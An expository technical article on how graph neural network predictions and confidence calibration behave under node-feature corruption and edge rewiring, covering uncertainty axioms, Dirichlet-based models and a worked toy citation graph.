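# How the predictions and confidence of graph neural networks should change when node features or edges shift

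## Graph predictions, confidence and the two kinds of shift

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts something about an item in a network from the item's own data and the data of the items it links to. The items are called nodes, the links edges, and a node's data its features. GNNs are used on social and financial networks, molecules, and collections of scientific papers that cite one another. The graph a model is used on is rarely identical to the one it was trained on. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, gives some of the usual reasons: social and financial networks evolve, and operators rewire sensor networks after failures. The model still produces labels after such changes, each with a probability, but it is hard to know how far to trust those probabilities.

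### Averaging over neighbours

Node classification means predicting a class for each unlabelled node in a graph where some nodes have labels. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their graph convolutional network (GCN) on citation graphs such as Cora, whose nodes are 2,708 papers on seven topics, connected by 5,429 citation links. Each node's features record the words in that paper. The GCN was trained on the labels of 20 papers per topic and predicted the rest from words and citations.

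Six invented papers, four about genetics and two about astronomy, illustrate the arithmetic. Each paper has two features, the counts of "gene" and "orbit" in its abstract.

| Paper | True topic | "gene" | "orbit" | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | genetics | 2 | 1 | B, C, D |
| B | genetics | 3 | 0 | A, C |
| C | genetics | 2 | 0 | A, B |
| D | genetics | 3 | 1 | A, E |
| E | astronomy | 0 | 4 | D, F |
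| F | astronomy | 0 | 3 | E |

The simplest GNN does one round of averaging. It adds a paper's own word counts to those of the papers it links to, then divides by the number of papers in the sum. Paper A links to B, C and D, so its averaged "gene" count is (2 + 3 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5 and its averaged "orbit" count is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A's own counts, 2 and 1, lean only slightly towards genetics, and averaging with its neighbours widens the gap. Kipf and Welling's GCN also includes the node itself in the sum, but it weights each neighbour by how many links each of the two nodes has. It then multiplies the result by trained weights and repeats the step, so that papers two links away also contribute. Other GNNs replace the average with a maximum or a trained function (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*). *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier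 and colleagues, 2021) calls the influence of neighbours "network effects" and distinguishes predictions without network effects, which use only a node's own features, from predictions with them.

Averaging helps when linked papers tend to share a topic. Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. Here it is 5/6, or 0.83, because only the edge between D and E joins papers on different topics. That edge causes paper D to be misclassified as astronomy. D's own word counts favour genetics, 3 to 1, but E's four uses of "orbit" bring the averages to 1.67 for genetics and 2.00 for astronomy.

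A graph with low homophily is heterophilic. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, give the example of fraudsters, who rarely link to other fraudsters. They also warn against comparing raw homophily between graphs. If every node had exactly one neighbour in each class, homophily would be 1/2 with two classes and 1/10 with ten, although links would not favour any class in either graph. Their recommended measure, adjusted homophily, subtracts the share of same-class edges expected from the classes' link counts alone, then rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilic graph scores 1. The six papers score 0.56 on this measure. Neighbours can still be informative when homophily is low. In a dating network where most edges join opposite genders, a person's contacts are good evidence of that person's gender.

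### Confidence and calibration

This example uses paper A's two averages, 2.5 and 0.5, directly as its logits, the raw class scores (a trained model would first apply learned weights). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so genetics gets e^2.5/(e^2.5 + e^0.5) = 0.88. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the logits, so a gap of 2 always gives 88%. Halving both logits would keep the predicted topic but lower the confidence to 73%. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence, rescales logits in this way.

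Whether 88% is the right confidence depends on how often such predictions are correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. No finite sample has enough predictions at every exact confidence level to check this, so researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions.

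Suppose the model labels 100 further papers:

| Papers in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.065. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and ECE counts both kinds of error alike. A rise in ECE under a shift therefore doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. This matters because, as Bahi points out, GNNs are often underconfident before any shift, unlike most image classifiers. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. If a collection were split evenly between genetics and one other topic, a model that predicted "genetics" with 50% confidence for every paper would have an ECE of zero.

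### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model can have a confidence of 50% for two reasons. The paper it is classifying may fall between two topics, as one on the chemistry of life on other planets might, so that even editors who had read thousands like it would split evenly. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data would not remove it. Alternatively, the paper's abstract may be unlike anything in the training set, so the model lacks the information to classify it. More data could reduce this second kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic.

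A Dirichlet distribution can express both a prediction and how much evidence supports it, which a single probability cannot. It is a distribution over the class probabilities, and it assigns each class a positive count. The counts divided by their total give the mean prediction. The total, which Stadler and colleagues call the evidence, determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated around that mean. In the simplest use on a graph, which Chen and colleagues describe, every node starts with the same small prior counts and adds one to a class's count for each neighbour with that label. With a prior of (1, 1) and three neighbours labelled genetics, paper A has counts of (4, 1), which give a mean of 80% for genetics and total evidence of 5.

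The counts (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give a mean of 50% for the probability of genetics. With (50, 50), that probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is almost certainly close to 50%. With (1, 1), the standard deviation is 0.29, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, give a formula for the information that the true label would carry about the underlying probabilities. It comes to 0.005 nats for (50, 50) and 0.19 for (1, 1), about forty times as much. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) observes that multiplying all the counts by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged. An ordinary softmax output corresponds to the mean alone, so it doesn't show how much evidence is behind the prediction.

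Papers disagree about how to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues take the entropy of the mean prediction as aleatoric uncertainty, which makes (50, 50) and (1, 1) equally ambiguous. Ulmer and colleagues use that entropy as the total uncertainty and count as aleatoric only the part that remains on average once the class probabilities are known, which is 0.69 nats for (50, 50) and 0.50 for (1, 1). For epistemic uncertainty, suppose only two models remain plausible, one certain of genetics and the other certain of astronomy. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of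 data from the deployment setting would remove the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind would. This is a practical concern for graphs, because a million more garbled abstracts may never reveal a paper's topic, while a look at its PDF would. The graph literature mostly treats epistemic uncertainty as a lack of evidence behind a prediction.

### Damaged features and rewired edges

A feature shift is a change in node features between training and use, such as added noise, with the edges unchanged. An edge shift is a change in which nodes are connected, with the features unchanged. Formal definitions differ a little. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) defines feature shift as a change in the distribution of features given the label, and its "structure shift" as a change in the joint distribution of edges and labels. *Matcha* (2024) divides structure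 shifts into changes in the number of edges per node and changes in homophily.

The six papers illustrate how each kind of shift spreads through the graph. In the feature shift, a text-extraction fault replaces B's abstract with one that contains "orbit" nine times but never "gene". In the edge shift, B has its original abstract again, and A is linked to E and F instead of B and C. This lowers homophily from 0.83 to 0.50 and adjusted homophily from 0.56 to just below zero. The model does not change in either case.

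| Paper | Before | B's features damaged | A's links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | genetics, 88% | astronomy, 73% | astronomy, 73% |
| B | genetics, 88% | astronomy, 88% | genetics, 92% |
| C | genetics, 88% | astronomy, 88% | genetics, 92% |
| D | astronomy, 58% | astronomy, 58% | astronomy, 58% |
| E | astronomy, 84% | astronomy, 84% | astronomy, 73% |
| F | astronomy, 97% | astronomy, 97% | astronomy, 88% |
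| Mean confidence | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 33% | 67% |

A bad abstract affects every paper that includes it in its average. A and C both get the wrong topic, even though their own features and links are correct. B's new label has the same confidence as its old one, because a gap of 2 between the logits gives 88% whichever topic is ahead. Rewiring leaves every abstract intact and changes only which abstracts go into each average. B and C become more confident because they have lost a neighbour whose abstract was less clear than their own. A's output is "astronomy, 73%" under both shifts, so nobody could tell from it which shift had happened.

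A Dirichlet count over labelled neighbours behaves differently again. After rewiring, paper A has one neighbour in genetics and two in astronomy, so its counts go from (4, 1) to (2, 3). The mean moves closer to even because the neighbours' labels are now mixed, but the total stays at 5 because there are as many neighbours as before.

The figures come from a graph built to make the arithmetic easy to follow, so they show what averaging can do but not how often it has that effect.

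### When the right label changes too

So far, paper A has remained a genetics paper and its new links were errors, made for example by a program that misread the reference list. This is a corrupted observation, because only the record of the paper has changed. If paper A's authors had instead swapped those references because the work had moved towards astronomy, the model would receive the same graph, but "astronomy" might now be the right answer.

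When an observation is corrupted, the model should lower its confidence, because bad measurement adds uncertainty, but keep its answer if the remaining sound information supports it. Chen and colleagues express this added uncertainty as the variance in the expected label across all the true features that might lie behind the observed ones. When the change is real, the model should base its answer on the new facts. The input can be identical in both cases, so a model can only tell them apart with outside knowledge, such as how often the program misreads references.

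The common assumption that the probability of a label given the graph stays the same obscures the difference between real change and corruption. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) includes this assumption in its definitions of both shifts. A real change can satisfy it, since the label changes along with the graph. Corruption generally violates it. For example, an abstract full of "orbit" used to indicate an astronomy paper, but paper B's abstract is full of "orbit" because its file is faulty.

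In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often added edges change a node's most probable class, using synthetic graphs where that class can be calculated from the known generating rule. In one setting, the best possible classifier reached 68.4% accuracy from features alone and 91.7% from features and edges together. Adding one edge to a node of the other class changed the most probable class for 9.1% of nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. In a setting where features alone gave 99.3% accuracy, three such edges changed it for only 1.7%. They call a model over-robust if it keeps its old prediction after the most probable class has changed. This is a fault only if the new edges are real information about the node, because a model should keep its prediction when the edges are forged.

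Real changes are also hard for models in practice. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) finds that in evolving graphs, accuracy is up to 50 percentage points lower on nodes that truly change class than on stable nodes. The features and neighbourhoods of the nodes that change class also drift more than those of other nodes, but among them, the amount of drift hardly correlated with whether the model classified them correctly.

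### Spotting shifted nodes, and deciding what a person reviews

An uncertainty score can help detect the nodes that a shift has affected. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of shifted nodes detected against the share of normal nodes falsely flagged. AUROC equals the probability that the score ranks a random shifted node as more uncertain than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the score is 100% minus confidence, the damaged abstract B is more uncertain than F, ties with C, and is less uncertain than A, D and E. With the tie counted as a half, the AUROC is 1.5/5 = 0.30, which is worse than chance.

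A high AUROC for detecting shifted inputs would not show that confidence reflects prediction error either. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score for this task does not depend on the prediction error. On a graph, a perfect detector would therefore flag B but pass A and C, whose features are sound but whose labels are just as wrong.

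Errors of this kind do most harm where a score decides which cases a person sees, as in Bahi's examples of fraud review and clinical triage. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) states that a policy for choosing those cases has to automate the ones the model gets right and send a person the ones it would get wrong, without wasting the person's time. Good confidence scores help with this. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), which is not about graphs, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing a predicted class. Withholding the 144 least confident predictions out of 718 then raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, from 0.522 to 0.560 on the rest.

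Suppose an editor checks every paper labelled with less than 80% confidence. Before any shift, the editor checks only D, which is the only mistake. After the rewiring, the editor checks A, D and E, which catches both mistakes and adds one needless check. After the damage to B, the editor checks only A and D, while B and C are wrongly filed under astronomy at 88% confidence. Lowering all the confidences together would not fix this, because B and C rank above E, which is correct. Any threshold strict enough to catch B and C would make the editor check five of the six papers.

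## What confidence should do: the proposed axioms and the objections

After a fault in paper B's file, the averaging model classified B and C as astronomy with 88% confidence. Judging that confidence to be wrong before the true topics are known requires a standard for how uncertainty should depend on a node's features and neighbours. Stadler and colleagues proposed three axioms as such a standard for homophilic graphs. They kept the axioms informal to make them apply to any model and any measure of uncertainty.

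### Three axioms and their forerunners

Under one axiom, the prediction for a node without neighbours should depend only on that node's features, and should be more uncertain the more these differ from the training features. If the features are very unusual, the model should fall back on its prior, the prediction it would make with no information, and both kinds of uncertainty should be high.

Another axiom is that epistemic uncertainty should spread along edges. All else being equal, if a node's own features make its prediction more epistemically certain, its neighbours' predictions should become more certain too. Likewise, a node with anomalous features should make its neighbours' predictions less certain.

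The remaining axiom concerns aleatoric uncertainty. A node's prediction should be more ambiguous when its neighbours' predictions are ambiguous, or when they are clear but conflict. Conflict can make a node highly ambiguous even if none of its neighbours is. Stadler and colleagues argue that conflicting information from the neighbourhood creates irreducible uncertainty.

These axioms extend an earlier set by Eswaran, Günnemann and Faloutsos, in *The Power of Certainty*, for graphs whose nodes have no features, only links and some known labels. In their motivating example, Smith is choosing a phone. Alice has done her research and slightly prefers iOS, 60 to 40. Bob knows little about phones and prefers Android, 65 to 35. Belief propagation, a standard way to spread label probabilities through a graph, passes on the percentages without the certainty behind them, so it recommends Android because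 Bob's preference is stronger. Eswaran and colleagues wanted Alice to count for more, so they required that more certain neighbours have more influence on a node ("certainty pulls"). They also required that more certain neighbours make the node itself more certain ("certainty pools"), and that neighbours have no effect when a label has no bearing on who links to whom, as with blood groups among friends.

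"Certainty pools" became Stadler and colleagues' axiom on epistemic uncertainty. They have no separate axiom for "certainty pulls", although they expect a node with confident features to be convincing. "Certainty pulls" matters for accuracy because it determines which neighbour should prevail when two disagree.

### Expected trends under three shifts

A simplified version of Graph Posterior Network (GPN), the model that Stadler and colleagues built to satisfy their axioms, shows what the axioms imply. Suppose each genetics abstract gives 18 counts for genetics and 2 for astronomy, each astronomy abstract gives the reverse, and an unreadable abstract gives zero for both. The model averages the counts from paper A's abstract and those of its three neighbours, then adds a prior count of 1 for each topic.

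| Change around paper A | A's counts | Evidence | Probability of genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (19, 3) | 22 | 86% |
| B unreadable | (14.5, 2.5) | 17 | 85% |
| B, C and D unreadable | (5.5, 1.5) | 7 | 79% |
| All four unreadable | (1, 1) | 2 | 50% |
| Links to B and C replaced by links to E and F | (11, 11) | 22 | 50% |

When one abstract is unreadable, A loses almost a quarter of its evidence but hardly any confidence, because the remaining abstracts still agree. As more abstracts become unreadable, the evidence keeps falling, but confidence drops sharply only when no readable abstract is left. Rewiring, by contrast, leaves all the abstracts readable, so the evidence stays at 22, but their topics now conflict and the probability drops to 50%.

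The axioms do not cover accuracy, so predicting how it will change requires a further assumption. If "certainty pulls" holds, an unreadable abstract has little influence, and most predicted labels stay correct as long as some neighbours have intact abstracts. This does not protect against random rewiring, because the misleading neighbours also have intact abstracts. The trends below apply to a homophilic graph and a model that recognises corrupted features as unfamiliar.

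| Shift | Accuracy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node's features corrupted | Almost unchanged if its neighbours are sound | Little change if its neighbours agree | Rises for the node and its neighbours |
| Many nodes' features corrupted | Falls slowly, then quickly once few sound nodes remain | Rises as predictions return to the prior | Rises with the share of corrupted nodes |
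| Edges rewired at random | Falls as neighbours mislead | Rises as neighbours conflict | Roughly constant on average |

The entry on aleatoric uncertainty for a single corrupted node involves a judgement. Ambiguous neighbours should make a node more ambiguous only when all else is equal. A corrupted node's prediction becomes ambiguous because it falls back on the prior, but the node has also lost its evidence, so all else is not equal. In the count model, the corrupted node drops out of the average, so its ambiguity doesn't affect its neighbours. Another model could let some of the ambiguity through without breaking an axiom.

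The condition that the model recognises the corruption is also hard to meet. B's faulty abstract contained "orbit" nine times, which could look like strong evidence for astronomy. If the model treated it as such, the evidence around A and C would conflict, so aleatoric uncertainty would rise and the amount of evidence would not fall. Corruption that resembles another class therefore produces the same pattern as an edge shift.

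### Whether conflict between neighbours is reducible

Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, reject the idea that conflict between neighbours is always irreducible. In their example, the features of one node make the model very confident that the node belongs to the positive class, and the features of a linked node make it just as confident of the negative class. Neither prediction has much reducible or irreducible uncertainty until the model has to reconcile the two.

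Suppose the two nodes in the example have counts of (100, 10) and (10, 100). GPN averages counts, so with equal weights the result is (55, 55). This distribution is tightly concentrated around 50%, so the model is nearly certain that the two classes are equally likely. Yet each node's own distribution is concentrated near 91% or 9% and gives almost no probability to values around 50%.

Damke and Hüllermeier's model, LOP-GPN, instead uses linear opinion pooling, a method from decision analysis for combining the views of several experts. It starts from each node's own Dirichlet distribution, as GPN does, but takes a weighted average of the distributions themselves:

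- GPN: counts of node i = Σ_j w_ij × (counts of node j)
- LOP-GPN: distribution of node i = Σ_j w_ij × (distribution of node j)

The weights w_ij add up to 1 and are larger for nearby nodes. In the example, LOP-GPN produces a distribution with two peaks, at about 91% and 9%, and almost nothing in between. A follow-up paper, *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024), shows why GPN's prediction ends up in the middle. Averaging Dirichlet counts is equivalent to raising each density to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Each of the two confident predictions has a density close to zero at the other's peak, so the product is small at both peaks.

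The table splits the total uncertainty in the way Ulmer and colleagues do.

| Prediction | Probability of the positive class | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either node alone | 91% or 9% | 0.30 | below 0.01 |
| Counts averaged (GPN) | 50% | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| Distributions mixed (LOP-GPN) | 50% | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Both rules give a probability of 50% and the same total uncertainty, so a user who looks only at confidence would see no difference. The dispute is about whether more information could help. The choice of measure also matters, because both rules score 0.69 on Stadler and colleagues' measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

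The rules do give different confidence when one of the nodes lacks evidence. If the second node has counts of (1, 1) instead, averaging the counts gives 90% for the positive class, but mixing the distributions gives 70%. In a mixture, a node's effect on the mean depends on its weight and not on its evidence, so a neighbour with no evidence affects the mean as much as an equally weighted neighbour with plenty. LOP-GPN departs from "certainty pulls" in order to represent conflict better. This is a drawback for feature shifts, since an unreadable abstract would lower its neighbours' confidence even where their labels were not in doubt.

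Damke and Hüllermeier argue that conflict is epistemic because more data, which they take to mean more nodes, can reduce it. As a homophilic graph grows, most of a node's new neighbours will share its class and eventually outnumber the one that conflicts. They cite the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of how citation and social networks grow, in which a node's expected number of links rises with the square root of the number of nodes. A paper that joins with 3 links would have about 30 once the network is a hundred times larger. They accept that conflict is irreducible where neighbourhoods stay the same size, as in molecules or grids of pixels, but consider such graphs less common in node classification.

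This argument supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. If 27 of a paper's 30 eventual neighbours are about genetics, the early conflict arose only because the paper had few links. If 15 are about genetics and 15 about astronomy, the paper does fall between two fields. With only two neighbours, nobody can tell which case applies, so some of the uncertainty is epistemic, but more neighbours may not remove all of it.

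*Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the researchers who proposed the axioms, offers a reply to the objections. It studies which node a person should label next so that a model learns the most. In one example, one node is uncertain mainly because it links to a node of another class, and a second because none of its neighbours has a label. The paper classes uncertainty from the conflicting link as irreducible and uncertainty from the missing labels as epistemic. Labelling the second node does more to raise the model's confidence in the correct classes of the remaining nodes. The paper also proves that, for a Bayesian classifier that knows the form of the process behind the data, choosing the node with the highest epistemic uncertainty maximises the relative gain in the probability of those correct classes.

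For Fuchsgruber and colleagues, more data means more labels on a fixed graph, while for Damke and Hüllermeier it means a larger graph. Each classification can be right under its own definition. An analyst who can pay for labels but cannot obtain new links has good reason to treat conflict as irreducible. But the reply is a better defence of the axiom than of GPN. In the same study's benchmark on five citation and co-purchase graphs, GPN's uncertainty did not guide labelling effectively, and no uncertainty estimate reliably beat choosing nodes at random.

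Under an edge shift, the conflict between A's neighbours may come from a wrong edge, a possibility neither side discusses at length. If a program has misread A's reference list, one of the conflicting neighbours is a mistake, and someone could resolve the conflict by looking at the paper. The two-peaked distribution describes this situation well, because A's topic is one or the other. If A really does combine genetics and astronomy, the single peak at 50% describes it better.

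Experiments have not settled the dispute. Damke and Hüllermeier discarded each model's most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN at almost every rejection rate on six citation and co-purchase graphs. Some of that advantage may come from better classification. In a related test on the Amazon Computers graph, LOP-GPN classified 90% of nodes correctly, and a GPN with the same edge weighting classified 84% correctly. LOP-GPN did worse than GPN only on three graphs, when predictions were ranked by the epistemic measure in the table above. That measure gives 0.39 to the two-peaked distribution and 0.19 to a flat one, so ranking by it can discard predictions based on conflicting evidence and keep those based on no evidence. Damke and Hüllermeier also removed some classes from the training labels of the CoraML citation graph and tried to detect nodes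 of those classes. LOP-GPN's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance, while its aleatoric score reached 0.89.

Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) challenge both sides most directly in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*. They point out that principles defined on one fixed graph cannot show whether uncertainty is reducible, and they find that the epistemic uncertainty of both GPN and LOP-GPN stays roughly flat as synthetic graphs grow. LOP-GPN therefore labels conflict as epistemic without showing the reduction in uncertainty that was supposed to justify the label. They add that a larger graph isn't always more data about the same process, because in many models of sparse random graphs, a piece cut from a large graph does not follow the same distribution as a small graph generated directly.

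Damke and Hüllermeier had already softened their position in *CUQ-GNN*. They concede that it is hard to know in advance whether a conflict is reducible, and that this may vary between regions of one graph. They propose that the model learn from data how to combine neighbours, which gives up any guarantee about how its uncertainty will behave. It is therefore safer to expect an edge shift to raise total uncertainty than to predict how that uncertainty will divide into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

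### When neighbours normally differ in class

The axioms on epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both rely on homophily. If linked papers usually share a topic, a neighbour with a clear topic is evidence about the paper, and two neighbours on different topics are a reason for doubt. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that in heterophilic graphs, two linked nodes might reasonably have quite different uncertainty.

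Conflict among a node's neighbours can even be the best evidence of its class. In a market where buyers and sellers trade only through brokers, a trader whose contacts are half buyers and half sellers is almost certainly a broker. Yet under the axiom on conflict, that trader should be among the most ambiguous nodes in the graph.

The axiom on epistemic uncertainty is less fragile, as earlier work on graphs without features shows. Eswaran and colleagues use a compatibility matrix, which gives how likely each class is to link to each other class. In their dating example, talkative people pair with silent ones 80% of the time. Their method, NetConf, converts a neighbour's counts before passing them on, so 10 counts for "talkative" become 6 for "silent" (the factor is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6). The neighbour's certainty still makes the node more certain, but of the opposite class. If the pairing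 were 50–50, the factor would be zero and even the most certain neighbour would add nothing.

NetConf predicted gender with 75.0% accuracy on Pokec, a Slovak social network of 1.6 million users in which friends are slightly more likely to be of opposite genders. Belief propagation reached 73.8%. The gain is small, and NetConf needs the compatibility matrix in advance. An edge shift can change how classes link, which makes the matrix wrong and causes confident neighbours to add evidence for the wrong class.

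Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why disagreement need not mean ambiguity in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*. They prove that a node's neighbours can add at most the information they carry about its label minus the relevant part that the node's own features already supply. Neighbours that resemble the node mostly repeat what its features show, while different ones can add new information, which a method may lose if it averages their uncertainty into the node's own.

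Their experiments support this. They trained a classifier with some classes left out and measured how well different scores detected nodes of those classes. The basic score, energy, is calculated from the size of a node's logits. Two energy-based methods, GNNSafe and GEBM, also spread scores along edges.

| Score | CoraML (homophilic) | Roman Empire (heterophilic) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, not spread | 0.76 | 0.73 |
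| GNNSafe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GEBM | 0.81 | 0.54 |

All three scores come from the same type of classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of spreading fairly well. Spreading improved detection on the homophilic graph and worsened it on the heterophilic one. On Amazon Ratings, another heterophilic graph, all three scores were close to chance. GPN's epistemic score fell from 0.82 on CoraML to 0.64 on Roman Empire and 0.52 on Amazon Ratings. This is weaker evidence against GPN's axioms because GPN classified only 49% of Roman Empire nodes correctly, against 88% for the classifier behind the other scores, so it may have failed there for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The paper's own method, which estimates how familiar a node is from all of the network's layers together, reached 0.77 on Roman Empire.

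Heterophily also complicates the expected trend under random rewiring. In a graph where links join nodes of the same class less often than they would by chance, random rewiring raises homophily even though it destroys information. A model whose confidence rises when a node agrees with its neighbours could therefore become more confident as its inputs get worse.

### Small shifts

The axiom on a node's own features is clear only for features far from the training data. GPN's guarantee has the same limit, since it concerns features scaled up without bound. For features slightly outside the usual range, Stadler and colleagues describe two reasonable demands and do not choose between them. Some researchers want models to be robust to small shifts, keeping their accuracy and confidence. Others want models to detect inputs from unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the training data, which requires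 uncertainty to rise.

Both demands make sense for the six papers. If a scanning error adds one "orbit" to paper C's abstract, C is still about genetics, and an alarm would waste the editor's time. But suppose a paper arrives on virology, which is not one of the model's topics. It may mention genes often and differ from the genetics papers no more than the damaged version of C does. Any label the model gives it will be wrong, so high confidence is a serious error. The size of the feature shift cannot distinguish these cases, because what matters is whether the correct answer has changed.

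Common tests implicitly assume an answer to this question. The heterophily study by Fuchsgruber and colleagues uses detection as its main measure of quality and includes noise drawn to resemble the training features, so a model does well if it flags the noisy nodes, even where it still labels them correctly. Calibration instead requires confidence to match accuracy, so if accuracy on slightly noisy nodes stays at 90%, their average confidence should too. A model whose confidence did not change at all under harmless noise would be well calibrated but have a detection AUROC of 0.5.

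A model can meet both demands by reporting two numbers, as GPN does: the evidence from a node's own features and the evidence after its neighbours have contributed. The first can be used to flag C's abstract as unusual, while the second can still support confidence in C's label. Stadler and colleagues expected the second number to be poor at detecting isolated noisy nodes, since a model can often recover the right class for such a node from its neighbours.

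The combined score is more useful for detecting unfamiliar classes, because virology papers tend to cite one another, so a whole neighbourhood lacks evidence. On the Amazon Photos graph, the AUROC for detecting nodes from left-out classes was 0.77 with features alone and 0.92 with neighbours included. This advantage depends on the unfamiliar nodes being linked to each other. A lone virology paper that cites only genetics papers would take on their evidence and receive a confident, wrong label. A scanning error that affected every paper in one journal could also look like a new topic.

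## An exactly solvable model of feature noise and rewired edges

The axioms give the direction in which uncertainty should move after a shift, but not the amount. Calculating the amount requires data for which the true probability of every label is known. Bahi does this for a simple random graph and a GNN that starts out perfectly calibrated on it. The GNN becomes overconfident both when its features get noisier and when random edges replace real ones. Feature noise is harder to notice. In the example below, it lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points but changes mean confidence by less than one point.

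### A random graph with known probabilities

The graph comes from the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which generates random graphs whose edges and features both depend on hidden classes. Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues proposed it in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2018) to study when an algorithm can recover the classes without labels. One of their examples is political blogs from the 2004 US presidential election, where a blog's links and words both indicate its leaning. The model assumes that, once the classes are known, the features carry no further information about the edges. Edges and features are then separate evidence about the classes, and their strengths add. If strengths are scaled so that recovery requires a total above 1, edges at 0.6 and features at 0.6 are enough only when combined.

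In Bahi's two-class version, half the nodes could be genetics papers and half astronomy papers. Each paper's score is +μ for genetics or −μ for astronomy, plus zero-mean Gaussian noise with variance v. With many features, the score is the paper's position along the line through the two class centres. The signal-to-noise ratio is ρ = μ²/v. Papers on the same topic link with one probability and papers on different topics with another, and these two probabilities determine the homophily h.

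Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use μ = 1 and v = 1, so ρ = 1, with h = 0.8 and ten neighbours per paper. A classifier that ignored the links and called every paper with a positive score "genetics" would be right 84% of the time.

### What averaging does to the score

Bahi's GNN averages the scores of a paper's neighbours, leaving out the paper itself, and multiplies the average by a constant a to get a logit. A positive logit means "genetics". The model is linear because it only averages and multiplies. Bahi points out that SGC, a simplified GCN used in practice, performs the same computation.

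Consider a genetics paper. Each neighbour is also about genetics with probability h, so its expected score is hμ − (1 − h)μ = (2h − 1)μ. Individual neighbours differ from this for two reasons. Their topics vary, which contributes a variance of 4h(1 − h)μ², and their scores are noisy, which contributes v. Averaging over d neighbours leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by d:

- mean of the average = (2h − 1)μ
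- variance of the average = (4h(1 − h)μ² + v)/d

In the example, the mean is 0.6, or −0.6 for an astronomy paper, and the variance is (0.64 + 1)/10 = 0.164 in both cases. With enough neighbours the average is close to Gaussian, and its sign then gives the right topic 93% of the time.

So averaging beats the paper's own score here, 93% to 84%, but it would not with few neighbours or low homophily. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) shows that, in the two-class notation used here, averaging helps a node with more than 1/(2h − 1)² neighbours, which means at least 3 at h = 0.8 and at least 12 at h = 0.65. The threshold leaves out the variation in the neighbours' topics. Including it, as Bahi's variance does, raises these minimums to 5 and 22.

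### The calibration slope

Write m for the mean logit of genetics papers and s² for its variance. Astronomy papers have mean −m and the same variance. If a paper has logit t, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is about genetics as the ratio of the two Gaussian densities at t:

exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) / exp(−(t + m)²/2s²) = exp(2mt/s²)

The log-odds, the logarithm of these odds, are therefore t multiplied by 2m/s². Bahi calls this factor the calibration slope, κ. The GNN, however, converts its logit to a probability with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which is the softmax for two classes. For a prediction with a logit of size t:

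- stated confidence = σ(t)
- true accuracy = σ(κt)

We calibrate the GNN on the source graph by choosing the constant a so that κ equals 1. In the example, a = 2 × 0.6/0.164 = 7.3. A paper whose neighbours average 0.27 then gets a logit of 2 and a confidence of 88%, and such papers are about genetics 88% of the time.

The constant stays the same when the GNN moves to a new graph, but its correct value may change. The GNN is overconfident if κ < 1 and underconfident if κ > 1. Dividing all logits by a temperature T changes the confidence to σ(t/T). In this model, setting T = 1/κ corrects the confidence of every prediction, because σ(t/T) then equals the true accuracy at every t.

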